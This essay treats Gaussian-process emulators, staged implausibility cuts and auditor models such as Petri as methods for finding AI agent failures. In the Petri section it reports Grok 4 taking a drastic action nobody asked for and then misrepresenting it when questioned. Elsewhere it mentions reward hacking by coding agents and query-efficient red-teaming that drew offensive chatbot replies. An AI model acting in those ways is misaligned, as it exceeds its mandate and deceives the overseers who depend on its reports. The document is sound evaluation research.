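Real agents give noisy scores, and noise can hide a bad fit. In *Diagnostics for Stochastic Gaussian Process Emulators*, Baker, Challenor and Eames (2019) built an emulator that treated much of a function's real variation as noise. When they checked it on 50 single runs, the standard diagnostics showed almost nothing wrong, because the errors were small relative to the noise the emulator predicted.

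They then used another 50 runs as five repeats at each of ten inputs, and compared the averages and the variances separately with the predictions. Two of the ten averages fell outside their 95% intervals, one very far outside. Nine of the ten variances were lower than predicted. An emulator that overpredicts variance like this could lead an evaluator to mistake a real pocket of failures for a few unlucky runs.

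An evaluator with 20 held-out runs could therefore use them to run four scenarios five times each. This tests the noise estimate better but covers fewer scenarios, so it may be best to alternate between the two designs from wave to wave.

### Signs of a bad fit and what to do

| Sign in the held-out runs | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5% of errors beyond 3, with no pattern | Variance too small | Increase $\tau$ and repeat the cut |
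| Large errors close to fitted runs | Length-scale too long | Shorten it and add runs |
| Errors of the same sign in one part of the space | Wrong trend | Change the trend, or fit that part separately |
| Acceptable single errors but a large $D$ | Wrong length-scale, or an area with too few runs | Add runs where the errors conflict |
| Acceptable single runs but wrong averages over repeats | Noise estimate too high | Estimate the noise from repeats |
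| Nearly all errors between −0.5 and 0.5 | Variance too large | Reduce it, or accept more waves |

Only the last fault is fairly harmless, because an overcautious emulator wastes runs but rarely removes a failure.

*Emulator diagnostics*, an online tutorial for the hmer package, describes an automatic remedy for overconfidence, which raises the emulator's standard deviation by 10% at a time until the emulator no longer cuts any held-out input that matches the data. In a search for rare failures, this loop would usually stop at once, because the held-out runs contain no failures for the emulator to cut wrongly. The evaluator should instead adjust the variance until the standardised errors look right. This can change decisions considerably. For example, if the evaluator doubles every standard deviation, scenario A reaches 0.80 and returns to the search.

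After correcting the emulator, the evaluator needs new held-out runs, because the emulator will look accurate on the runs used to correct it. Passing this new check is still limited evidence. *Inference of the low-energy constants in Δ-full chiral effective field theory* (2023), a nuclear-physics paper, warns against trusting such diagnostics blindly because they depend on the runs chosen for fitting and checking. The evaluator also needs separate runs to check the scenarios that earlier waves cut.

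### Auditing the discarded region

The direct way to check the discarded scenarios is to run the agent on a random sample of them, drawn without using the emulator's predictions. Runs from the earlier waves can't be part of this check, because the evaluator used them to decide what to cut.

After the third wave, the search has discarded 9,850 scenarios. Suppose that the evaluator audits 300 of them and all 300 pass. If $K$ failures remain among $M$ discarded scenarios, the chance that $n$ audit runs miss all of them is about

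$$\left(1 - \frac{n}{M}\right)^K$$

With $n$ = 300 and $M$ = 9,850, this probability falls to 5% at $K$ = 97. So at 95% confidence, the discarded scenarios could still include about 97 failures, almost twice as many as the whole test space contains. The $3/p$ rule gives nearly the same answer, a failure rate of up to 1% among the discarded scenarios.

| Clean audit runs | Missed failures excluded at 95% confidence | Chance of detecting at least one of 14 missed failures | Total runs, including the search |
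|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 97 or more | 35% | 750 |
| 1,000 | 28 or more | 78% | 1,450 |
| 1,900 | 14 or more | 95% | 2,350 |
| 4,400 | 5 or more | Over 99.9% | 4,850 |

If the search has discarded 14 failures, an audit of 300 runs finds none of them about two times in three. Kaur calls the equivalent error on benchmarks false certification. A model that gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts in AdvBench.

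Ruling out even five missed failures takes about 4,400 clean runs, ten times as many as the search itself. The total of 4,850 is still less than the 8,800 runs that random testing needs to find 45 failures, but the reduction has shrunk from almost 20-fold to less than 2-fold. The staged search uses few runs largely because it leaves most of the test space unexamined, so an evaluator who wants strong evidence about that space needs many more runs there.

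If an audit run fails, the evaluator should test similar scenarios, refit the emulator with the new results and reconsider the cuts near those scenarios. One failure in 300 audit runs also weakens the bound, so about 150 failures could remain.

Repeating the audit after each repair until one finds no failures makes a false pass more likely. If 97 failures remained throughout, a single audit of 300 would find none of them 5% of the time, but at least one of five audits would find none 23% of the time. The same problem arises when lawyers use software to find the relevant documents in a large collection. They often sample the unread documents and stop if the sample contains nothing relevant. This tests elusion, the share of unread documents that are relevant. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, point out that repeating the test until it succeeds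 biases the result, because the process is more likely to stop on a lucky sample.

An evaluator can avoid this by fixing the number of audits in advance and making each one stricter. With three planned audits, each needs about 410 clean runs instead of 300 to exclude the same failure rate with 95% confidence overall.

Lewis and colleagues propose a different test, which measures the share of relevant documents found. The reviewers first label a random sample of documents. If the sample contains 14 relevant ones and the search later finds all 14 independently, they can be 95% confident that it has found at least 80% of the relevant documents in the collection. A search that finds less than 80% has at most a $0.8^{14}$, or 4.4%, chance of finding all 14.

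An evaluator could apply this test by finding 14 failures through random runs, withholding them from the emulator and checking whether the final region retains them all. In the example, finding them would take about 2,700 runs. Failures that users have already reported would be much easier to collect, but they are not a random sample and are probably the common or conspicuous ones, which the search was least likely to miss.

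### When to stop

In the invented example, the evaluator can decide when to stop from the number of runs alone. The third wave used 100 runs to remove 450 scenarios, so it was worthwhile. A fourth wave of 100 runs would test two-thirds of the remaining 150 scenarios, so the evaluator may as well test all 150.

Many searches end with a region too large to test completely. In that case the evaluator needs another rule for when to stop, preferably one chosen before the first wave. *Investigating Complex HPV Dynamics Using Emulation and History Matching* (2024), a study of a simulated viral infection, based this decision on the aims of the analysis. It required enough runs that matched the data and an emulator whose uncertainty was no longer the main part of the implausibility denominator. An AI evaluator might aim to find 30 different failures to use in retraining, or a region small enough to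 describe in a rule for users.

In their particle-collision study, Iskauskas and colleagues set four conditions, any one of which would end the search:

- More than 90% of the emulators had low uncertainty.
- A wave removed less than 5% of the remaining volume.
- The retained region was empty.
- A large enough share of the new runs matched the data well.

They stopped after three waves for one model and five for another because they were close to meeting several of the conditions, though they had not strictly met any. As a check, they fitted one more set of emulators, which removed a further 23% and 13% of the volume. Both searches should have continued under the 5% rule alone. Stopping may have been reasonable for physicists who wanted a range of good settings, but it shows that explicit rules still leave a lot to judgement.

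The retained region can also stop shrinking because the emulator has stopped improving. Salter and Williamson (2016), in *A comparison of statistical emulation methodologies for multi-wave calibration of environmental models*, tried history matching on a standard test function that models water flow through a borehole using eight inputs. In one search, the retained region stayed at about 0.84% of the space between the second and third waves. Their automatic fitting procedure had chosen a trend that used only three of the eight inputs. With a better trend, the region fell to 0.36%, compared with the 0.11% that a perfect emulator would have retained.

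An evaluator can investigate a plateau by testing a few randomly chosen retained scenarios. If a large share of them fail, the search may be close to the true failure region. If almost none fail, the evaluator should try a different trend or a new set of runs before giving up.

An empty region would also end the search, and any claim of safety would then depend on the audit.

### What the evaluator may claim

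Suppose the search found 36 failures and the audit of 300 found none. The evaluator could write: "The agent scored 0.70 or more on 36 of our 10,000 scenarios. We tested 300 scenarios chosen at random from the 9,850 that the search discarded, and none reached 0.70. At 95% confidence, fewer than 97 of the discarded scenarios would reach 0.70."

The data support a failure rate between 0.36% and about 1.3% of scenarios. The lower figure is not the agent's failure rate, because it counts every untested scenario as a pass. The 24% failure share in the last 150 scenarios is not a failure rate either, because the search selected them for their high predicted scores. The discarded scenarios may include failures. The search found 36 failures out of a possible 132 or so, so the evaluator can say only that it found at least 27% of them.

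*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, makes the related point that a bound is not a measurement. The 1% figure from a clean audit of 300 is an upper bound on the share of discarded scenarios that fail, and the true share could be zero.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported 0% with no denominator or rounding convention does not establish that there were no failures. One failure in 300, for example, rounds to 0%. The evaluator should therefore report the counts, how the audit sample was drawn, the definition of failure and the confidence level. The evaluator should also report the number of audits made, because a reader who doesn't know that four earlier audits found failures will put too much trust in a fifth that found none.

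*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which describes a protocol for AI evaluation, is a good model for wording the result. One test of the protocol produced no false positives among 20 components. The paper reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-positive rate, compares it with a tolerance of 20% set in advance, and states that the result does not cover kinds of components outside the sample. The invented audit's result likewise covers only these 10,000 scenarios, this version of the agent and this grader. The audit also gives every scenario equal weight, so its result bounds the failure rate in use only if users meet the scenarios equally often.

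An evaluator who mainly wants such a bound has little reason to use the staged search. The search and audit took 750 runs and bounded the failure share at about 1.3%. With 750 random runs, the evaluator would expect about four failures and a bound of about 1.2%. The staged search is more useful to a developer who wants failures to study, because it finds 36 instead of about four.

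## Evidence from language models, and the comparison with adaptive red-teaming

No published study seems to have tested staged implausibility cuts on a language model. Recent papers on history matching still concern simulators. Iskauskas and colleagues studied particle collisions, and *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (2026) applies the method to climate. The nearest evidence for language models comes from methods that use a Gaussian process (GP) to choose tests but do not make staged cuts. The main alternative to these methods is adaptive red-teaming, in which a second language model usually writes the tests.

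An emulator can only help if features of the input predict where failures occur. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) gives some evidence that they do. It studies prompts on which a model fails only some of the time. A few samples per prompt may estimate the overall failure frequency reasonably well but miss many of these prompts. Among prompts with the same number of failures in those first samples, information from the prompt itself helped predict where further sampling would reveal failures.

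### ProEval's search rule

The method closest to a staged cut is ProEval, the Google DeepMind framework from Huang and colleagues. At each step, it gives every untested input the value

$$\alpha(x) = \begin{cases} s^2(x) & \text{if } m(x) + \beta s(x) \ge \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and tests the input with the highest value. The condition is the one-sided implausibility cut turned round. With β = 3, the inputs that satisfy it are exactly those that the cut would retain. Among them, ProEval tests the one whose score is most uncertain.

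A high β is better for mapping a failure region, and a low one for collecting likely failures. In the coding-agent example with λ = 7, tasks of 7, 8.5 and 10 hours all satisfy the condition when β is 3, and the search would test the 10-hour task next because its standard deviation is largest. When β is 0, an input qualifies only if it has at least a 50% chance of reaching λ. None of those tasks would qualify, since the highest predicted score was 5.8.

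Unlike history matching, ProEval never permanently discards an input. Its GP covers all the inputs and uses every test result, like the global emulator that Holden and colleagues recommend, so an unexpected failure can bring similar inputs back into the search. This only helps if the search tests an input close to where the GP is wrong. A pocket of failures that the GP confidently predicts to be safe can stay excluded throughout.

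The other large difference is where the initial information comes from. A history match usually gets it from its own first wave of simulator runs. ProEval estimates the GP's starting mean and correlations from other models' results before testing the new model. These estimates can replace much of the first wave, provided that the new model fails in similar ways to the old ones.

### Failures found in 100 tests

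Huang and colleagues tried the search on Gemini 2.5 Flash with a budget of 100 tests and repeated each search ten times. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning. A wrong answer counted as a failure. Some methods chose questions from a fixed pool, and others had Gemini 3 Pro write new ones. The GP results below use ordinary text embeddings as coordinates.

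| How the search got its questions | Failures, GSM8K | Failures, StrategyQA | Diversity, GSM8K | Diversity, StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the pool | 7.0% | 17.3% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| GP choice from the pool | 30.0% | 48.0% | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Written without guidance | 7.3% | 30.3% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Written from random examples | 6.3% | 22.3% | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Written from GP-chosen examples | 27.7% | 40.3% | 0.73 | 0.71 |
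| Written from GP-chosen examples on a set topic | 31.3% | 26.0% | 0.73 | 0.74 |

With a fixed pool, the GP found about four times as many failures as random choice on GSM8K and almost three times as many on StrategyQA. On GSM8K, it also found its first failure after 4 tests, compared with about 12 for random choice.

These figures are the share of tests that failed, which differs from the share of all failures that the search found. If the GSM8K pool was the whole set of 1,319 questions that the team used, a 7% failure rate implies about 92 failures, and the search found 30 of them. The same calculation for StrategyQA gives 48 out of about 277. Both are good results for a developer who wants examples to study, but the searches missed most of the failures. For StrategyQA, no method could have found all 277 with only 100 tests.

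The failures from the pool were also less varied. Half of the diversity measure depends on how evenly the questions spread over topics, and half on how different their embeddings are. The formula's scaling of the second half caps the measure at 0.75, so a difference of 0.04 or 0.05 is larger than it looks. On GSM8K, the GP's choices spread slightly more evenly over topics than random ones, but their embeddings were closer together, as expected from a method that infers failures from similar failures. Testing the most uncertain input was meant to reduce this clustering, but evidently did so only in part.

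Huang and colleagues also trained the embeddings on other models' results so that distances would reflect shared difficulty. This did not help the pool search, which found failure rates of 28% on GSM8K and 46% on StrategyQA. For written questions, it lowered the GSM8K failure rate to about 21%. Ordinary embeddings were usually good enough, at least for finding failures.

### When the search writes its own questions

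A fixed pool limits a search to questions that somebody has already written. ProEval can also create new questions by giving Gemini 3 Pro a few questions the GP selected as examples and asking for a new, harder one with its answer. On GSM8K, the target failed 27.7% of these new questions, compared with 6.3% when the examples were chosen at random.

Part of that gap may come from the instructions. On GSM8K, the prompt with GP-chosen examples included an instruction to mimic their reasoning pattern, and the prompt with random examples did not. On StrategyQA both prompts included this instruction, and the GP-chosen examples led by 40.3% to 22.3%, a factor of 1.8. This is a fairer estimate of what the GP's choice of examples added than the factor of 4.4 on GSM8K, though the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

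On StrategyQA, Gemini 3 Pro with no examples reached 30.3%, which beat the GP-guided method with set topics and came close to the 33.0% of both methods with trained embeddings. If an evaluator can get nearly as many failures by asking a strong model for questions, the case for using a GP depends on whether it produces more varied questions, which it did to some extent.

This result may be peculiar to one pair of models. Across the two benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed between 2.6% and 15.1% of unguided questions from five other generators, and between 18.9% and 39.8% of their questions based on GP-chosen examples. Gemma 3 27B failed only 20.5% of Gemini 3 Pro's unguided questions, although it failed more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash on every kind of guided question. Guidance also helped against a stronger target, GPT-5, which failed 15.4% of StrategyQA-style questions based on GP-chosen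 examples and 5.1% of unguided ones.

Some of these failures come from faulty questions. Huang and colleagues give a problem about the ages of Peter and Quinton as an example of a failure. One sentence in the problem implies that Quinton is 25½ and another that he is 13⅓, so no answer could have been right. A search that rewards failures will tend to favour broken questions, because every model fails them.

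The team checked 80 generated questions by hand and found that Gemini 3 Pro had answered 90% of them correctly. On five of the eight it got wrong, the target had given the same wrong answer, so those failures were recorded as passes. They conclude that the true failure rates are, if anything, higher than the measured ones. But the check mixed questions from guided and unguided methods, so it does not show whether guidance produces more broken questions.

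### Where ProEval's emulator does badly

ProEval also estimates a model's average error, and those results show that its emulator can be unreliable. With ordinary text embeddings and a budget of 1% of each benchmark, its estimates for Gemini 2.5 Flash were worse than random sampling on seven of nine benchmarks. They were worse on only one benchmark for GPT-4o and two for GPT-5. Each estimate came from a single run on between 7 and 20 questions, so luck probably explains some of the difference between models. Still, someone evaluating a new model would not know in advance whether to expect results like Gemini's or like GPT-4o's.

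Results from earlier models usually make better coordinates than text, but only if the earlier models resemble the new one. On GSM8K, choosing two source models badly could make the error up to 100 times as large as choosing them well. For Gemma 3 12B on the same benchmark, the estimate from earlier models' scores was off by 29.8 percentage points, compared with 6.3 for random sampling.

Huang and colleagues guard against this by grouping models that make similar mistakes and learning only from the new model's group. If the group contains fewer than three other models, ProEval gives no estimate. This happened in 17 of 78 experiments. Excluding them reduced the average error from 3.9 points over all 78 experiments to 2.7 points over the other 61. The excluded models are the unusual ones, whose failures an evaluator has most reason to look for. The proof that the estimates are unbiased does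 not help much here, because it assumes many more source models than test runs, and the experiments had at most 15 source models.

Such an emulator can still find three or four times as many failures as random choice because collecting failures only requires it to rank inputs roughly correctly. If it predicts every score 0.2 too low, the worst scenarios still have the highest predictions, so a search that starts with those will find them. An implausibility cut compares each prediction with a fixed λ, so the same error could remove every scenario just above the threshold. ProEval's results therefore support using a GP to choose what to test next, but they are much weaker evidence for using one to rule scenarios out without testing them. None of the reported measures counts the failures that the search condition excluded.

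### Bayesian red teaming

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) used a GP to guide attacks on language models before ProEval did. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, they looked for messages that made chatbots reply offensively. They represented each message by its embedding, tested a random sample, and fitted a GP to the scores that an automatic classifier gave the replies. They then chose messages with a high expected improvement, meaning the average amount by which their scores should exceed a reference value, and penalised messages whose wording resembled that of earlier successes.

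The main target was BlenderBot-3B, a chatbot with three billion parameters, and the limit was 20,000 queries. On a pool of a million machine-written messages, 10.3% of those selected with the GP produced an offensive reply, compared with 0.8% of those selected at random. On the other four pools, where failures were more common, selecting with the GP found two to four times as many failures as random selection. The gain was largest where failures were rarest, but five pools are too few to establish a pattern.

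A second version edited the messages by replacing words, and used another GP to choose among the edits. On the million-message pool, its success rate was 39.1%. Methods in which a language model wrote the messages reached between 5.4% and 12.0%, even though they also had access to the chatbot's replies to the entire pool, which added a million queries to their 20,000. Lee and colleagues call this access an unfair advantage.

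A much simpler method sometimes did better than the basic GP. In another pool, the 20,000 messages that a classifier rated most offensive in themselves had a success rate of 41.5%, compared with 11.4% for the GP using embeddings alone. When the team gave the GP that rating as an extra coordinate, its success rate rose to 52.5%. The GP could combine the two kinds of information, but it could not infer from embeddings alone the information that a ready-made classifier provided.

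These results are now mainly of historical interest. The chatbots were far weaker than current models, and a search of this size would cost \$36,800 at \$1.84 per agent run. A staged search with a few hundred runs would have much less data.

### How an auditor model searches

In current adaptive red-teaming, one language model acts as the tester. It receives a description of the behaviour to look for, writes a situation for the target, reads the response and decides what to do next. A third model usually grades the finished conversation. The search needs no numerical coordinates or kernel because the tester works directly with text.

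Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, works this way. Each audit starts from a seed, a short instruction describing a scenario to explore. The auditor model plays the user and invents the tools and their results. According to Anthropic, it can also roll back the conversation and try another approach. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026).

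*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is a related tool that starts from a behaviour instead of a scenario. The researcher names the behaviour, and Bloom generates scenarios for it and measures how often and how severely it occurs. The release included results for four behaviours on 16 models.

These tools adapt more within a conversation than between conversations. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran each target on all 181 seeds once with each of two auditors, which made 362 conversations per target. The auditor reacted to the target at every turn, but a failure on one seed did not change which seed came next. A GP search, by contrast, normally fixes each test before running it and uses the result to choose the next one.

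Other systems, such as *ProbeLLM* (2026), use earlier results to choose each test. *ProbeLLM* aims to find as many failure modes as possible within a fixed budget. A failure mode is a recurring group of failures with a common cause, so ten variations on one mistake count for less than ten different mistakes. Looking for distinct failure modes is closer to mapping a failure region than counting individual failures is.

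### What an auditor can do that an emulator cannot

An auditor can invent tests that vary things the evaluator did not choose in advance. A staged search of the coding agent's scenarios varies only task length, number of tools and conflict between instructions. If the agent fails only when a request comes from someone who claims to be a new employee, the search will miss this unless the evaluator included that claim as a setting. An auditor might think to test for it after reading a single reply.

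The auditor can also learn more from each run than the emulator can. Suppose the agent refuses a forbidden action and explains that it was unsure who had approved it. The emulator receives only a score of 2, while the auditor can read the explanation and then test the agent when approval is unclear in other ways. The auditor also starts with broad knowledge of language and of how people behave at work, whereas an emulator needs runs even to learn that two wordings of a request mean the same thing.

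The GP studies themselves support this argument. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, editing messages raised the success rate on the largest pool from 10.3% to 39.1%. In ProEval, new questions generated from GP-chosen examples produced nearly as many failures on GSM8K as questions from the pool, and the failures were much more varied. Both studies got their best results by combining a GP with a way of creating new text.

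Auditors can also find a pattern that nobody had specified. When Anthropic's researchers read the Petri conversations behind Grok 4's high deception scores, they found that the model would take a drastic action without being asked and then misrepresent it when questioned. A GP fitted to a deception score could have shown where scores were high, but not the sequence of events behind them.

### What an auditor leaves unsaid about the rest

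After 362 Petri conversations, an evaluator has transcripts and scores, but no list of the situations the auditor did not try. If the auditor finds 20 failures, the evaluator cannot tell whether another 20 or another 2,000 remain. If it finds none, the target may be safe, or the auditor may not have come up with a situation in which the target fails.

Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that Petri's absolute scores depend on the proportion of seeds that could plausibly bring out a behaviour, which they call "largely arbitrary". They recommend comparing models with each other instead. This is sensible for ranking models, but it isn't enough for mapping one model's failures.

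A low score can even mean that the behaviour was never tested. The 2026 version of Petri made scenarios more realistic, partly by introducing opportunities for bad behaviour later and less conspicuously. Several targets then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but the transcripts showed that some models had missed or ignored the opportunity.

The measured rate also depends heavily on the material available to the auditor. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for reward hacking, in which a coding agent completes an impossible task through an unintended workaround. They varied only this material and graded each audit from 1 to 10. In one pairing of auditor and target, access to the target's transcripts from a related benchmark raised the average score from 1.7 to 6.1. In another, access to an open-source codebase lowered it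 from 4.8 to 1.3.

Most of the increase remained when Slater and colleagues replaced the transcripts with the benchmark's abstract alone, so it did not come mainly from knowledge of the target's past behaviour. The abstract had apparently given the auditor a better idea of what to try. Each average comes from only about 20 audits, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance. An evaluator who uses an auditor to play the user in a staged search should therefore keep the auditor's model, prompt and reading material fixed.

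With a staged search, the evaluator can list exactly which scenarios were not tested. In the worked example, 9,850 scenarios were discarded, and the evaluator could test a random sample of them to bound their failure rate. But the list includes only scenarios the evaluator thought of, so the search may look complete while missing what would be an auditor's most interesting discoveries.

### Combining the two

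In *AutoODD*, Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025) argue for letting a language model propose tests and using a GP to keep track of them, because language models produce varied and realistic scenarios but give no measure of coverage or uncertainty. In their system, a language-model agent usually chooses the next test, and GPs record the results. In a small share of steps, such as one in ten, the system uses the GPs to choose the test instead.

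They tested the system on two image models, a classifier of coloured digits with 100 possible inputs and an aircraft detector with 1,440 combinations of weather, season, background and similar settings. On the aircraft detector, the search found failures faster with occasional GP choices than with occasional random ones, and it found many more failures than when the agent chose alone. The system did best when the failures followed a pattern, such as one missing colour, and worst when they were scattered at random.

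Martin and colleagues found that letting the agent consult the GPs whenever it liked performed much worse than forcing a GP choice at intervals, partly because the agent could pick inputs it had already tested. This suggests that an evaluator should enforce coverage in the search procedure rather than leave it to the agent's judgement. It is an open question whether the same holds for language-model targets, which have far more possible inputs, and with agents more capable than those of 2025.

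### What a fair comparison would need

Nobody has compared a staged search with a modern auditor on the same target, and the existing studies show how easily such a comparison could go wrong. Comparing methods by their number of runs would be misleading because a run can involve very different amounts of work. A ProEval test is one question and one answer, while the auditor in Slater and colleagues' study had up to 60 turns to plan and carry out a single audit.

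The evaluator should give both methods the same number of runs on the same kind of task and report each method's total cost. If an agent run costs \$1.84 and the auditor adds \$2, \$1,000 pays for about 260 audited runs or 540 ordinary ones. The total should also include the cost of writing rejected tests and the cost of staff time spent choosing settings and checking emulators. On a small evaluation, the cost of staff time could easily exceed the savings.

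Comparisons should also account for the information each method starts with. ProEval uses other models' results, Petri uses seeds that people have refined over many trials, and the text-generating methods in Lee and colleagues' study used a million extra replies from the target. ProEval's search for new questions also takes some initial observations of the target as input, and any runs that produced them should count towards the budget. An evaluator may reasonably use all the information available, but a comparison should give it to both methods or report results with and without it.

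Both methods favour tests with high scores, and some high scores are luck. The evaluator should therefore repeat each apparent failure a few times before counting it, using the same grader for both methods, and remove broken tests like the problem about Quinton's age. The comparison should also include random testing and unguided generation, since the latter did surprisingly well on StrategyQA.

The comparison should measure coverage as well as the number of confirmed failures. Suppose one method finds 60 failures in a single pocket and another finds 20 across four pockets. The first has a higher hit rate, but the second gives a developer three more problems to fix. Measuring coverage requires knowing where all the failures are, so the test space must be small enough to test completely. Running all 10,000 scenarios of the worked example once would cost \$18,400 at \$1.84 each. The evaluator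 could then give each method 450 runs and calculate the share of known failures, and of known pockets, that it found. Estimators designed for rare events could be tested in the same way if the comparison also included the failure rate.

A fixed list of scenarios would take away the auditor's main advantage, so the experiment needs two parts. In the first, the auditor would choose from the same 10,000 scenarios as the emulator, to test whether reading transcripts is a better guide to the next test than a GP. In the second, the auditor would write its own scenarios without restriction, and the evaluator would count the confirmed failures of kinds that are not on the list, to measure how much the list had left out.

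A test of the cut alone would take far less computation because it would require no new runs of the target model. Huang and colleagues have published the answers of more than a dozen models to each benchmark question. Anyone could hide one model's results, reveal them in waves of 100, apply the cut with β = 3 and count how many of that model's failures it removed.

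## What many-dimensional test spaces do to the cut

The coding-agent scenarios have only three settings, whereas a text embedding has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. An emulator predicts the score of an untested input mainly from runs near it, and in a high-dimensional space most inputs have no run nearby. How badly this affects an implausibility cut depends on how many dimensions influence the score and how smoothly the score changes along them.

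### How distance weakens the correlation

Take two random points in a cube with sides of length 1. Along each side, the squared difference between them averages 1/6. The squared distance is the sum of these squared differences, so in $d$ dimensions it averages $d/6$. At that distance, the squared exponential kernel gives a correlation of

$$\exp\left(-\frac{d}{12\ell^2}\right)$$

| Dimensions | Mean squared distance | Correlation, $\ell$ = 1 | Correlation, $\ell$ = 0.5 |
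|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 0.19 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 8.3 | 0.016 | 0.00000006 |

A length-scale of 1 is already long, since it equals the full range of each input. Vernon and colleagues write the kernel without the 2 in its denominator, so a length-scale of 1 gives them correlations of 0.72, 0.036 and 0.0002.

Some runs will be closer than average, but this helps only when there are very many runs. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, spread points evenly over the cube and used a length-scale of 0.5. In 18 dimensions, they needed about 3,000 points before the GP differed visibly from one that treats all points as unrelated. In 24 dimensions, 5,000 points were not enough.

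### Two ways for the cut to fail

Suppose the evaluator has made one noise-free run, which scored 1. With $\mu$ = 3, $\tau$ = 2 and λ = 7 as before, an input with correlation $\rho$ to that run has a predicted score of $3 - 2\rho$ and a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The search cuts the input if $m(x) + 3s(x)$ is below 7, which requires $\rho$ to be at least 0.54. The table applies this rule to an input at the typical distance from the run.

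| Dimensions | Length-scale | Correlation | $m(x)$ | $s(x)$ | $m(x) + 3s(x)$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.85 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 4.5 | Cut |
| 20 | 1 | 0.19 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 8.5 | Keep |
| 50 | 1 | 0.02 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 9.0 | Keep |
| 20 | 3 | 0.83 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 4.7 | Cut |

In 50 dimensions, the emulator has learned so little that it predicts roughly its starting mean and standard deviation. The optimistic score is then 9 nearly everywhere, so the search rules out almost nothing. This wastes the runs, though it doesn't discard any failures.

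The cut is safe only if the starting mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$ allow for a failure far from any run. If most scenarios score about 1, an evaluator might reasonably fit $\mu$ = 1 and $\tau$ = 1.5. The optimistic score far from any run, $\mu + 3\tau$, is then 5.5. This is below the failure threshold, so the search cuts every scenario in those regions. When failures are rare, the starting standard deviation should therefore not come from ordinary scores alone.

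The last row shows the other way to fail, where the true length-scale is 1 but the evaluator estimates 3. The emulator gives the input an implausibility of 5.1 instead of the correct 2.2, so the search cuts it. Under the true length-scale, the input has about a 1 in 78 chance of being a failure. If 10,000 scenarios lay at about this distance from a passing run, that one run would remove all of them, including about 130 failures.

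Such mistakes are easy to make with few runs. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, generated functions with a known length-scale of 1 and estimated it by maximum likelihood. The estimates varied far more in 50 dimensions than in 10. A prior on the length-scale reduced this variation, but it could also outweigh the data. With one common prior, the estimates in 50 dimensions stayed near the prior's most probable value, about a third of the true length-scale, even after 1,000 observations.

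The fitted length-scale can also stay at its starting value if that value is too short, because the likelihood then barely changes when the software adjusts it. An evaluator should check for this, since the software's default setting could otherwise determine which scenarios the search removes.

### Why simulators with 17 to 24 inputs were manageable

Galform has 17 inputs, but Vernon and colleagues used only five active inputs for each emulator in the first wave, eight in the second and third, and ten in the fourth. With a length-scale of 1, the correlation at the typical distance is 0.66 in five dimensions and 0.24 in 17.

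Their cubic polynomial trends also helped. A trend covers the whole space, so a run at one end of an input's range improves the prediction at the other end, however short the length-scale is. A full cubic has 56 coefficients in five inputs but 1,140 in 17, more than the 993 runs of the first wave could determine. Choosing active inputs therefore made it possible to fit the trend, and the Gaussian process only had to model the residual. GENIE-1's simple regressions guided a search through 24 inputs without a Gaussian process.

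*Investigating Complex HPV Dynamics Using Emulation and History Matching* gives a larger example, a study of human papillomavirus. Expert advice and sensitivity analysis reduced a long list of parameters to 33. The team tried about 500 settings in each of 16 waves, for a total of 8,000 settings and 180,000 runs including repeats, and ended with roughly $10^{-16}$ of the original space. Different outputs had different active inputs. For example, the transmission rate had more effect on cancers in younger women, and the reactivation of dormant infections on those in older women.

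The team added model discrepancy to allow for the parameters they had fixed. They also warn that fixing a parameter can hide combinations of values that match reality, which could mislead anyone who uses the model to plan vaccination. An AI evaluation could likewise miss a failure that appears only when a setting the evaluator left out takes an unusual value.

### Control systems have this structure more often than text

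Tests of vehicles and control systems often resemble the simulators. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023) covers systems that include an aircraft autopilot and a program that divides network bandwidth among traffic classes with different priorities. The inputs were either fixed options or numbers with known ranges. The score measured how comfortably a test passed or how badly it failed.

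Their search used surrogates, fast models that predict the score like an emulator. It skipped a test if the predicted verdict held even after allowing for prediction error. This is close to an implausibility cut, although the team combined seven types of surrogate instead of relying on a Gaussian process. They then derived simple rules from the results to describe when the system fails. On average, the rules classified 83% of tests correctly and caught 88% of the failures. About 72% of the tests they marked as failures were correctly marked.

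The rules also show how few inputs can matter. The network program had eight classes, but one rule for its failures used only the combined load on three of them. According to a rule for the autopilot, the plane would not reach its target altitude if the pilot pointed the nose down and kept the throttle low. Engineers learn nothing about the autopilot's design from that failure, and the team wanted to identify such unreasonable tests so that engineers could avoid them. The rules still missed 12% of failures, which would be a serious problem if an evaluator used them to declare the remaining tests safe.

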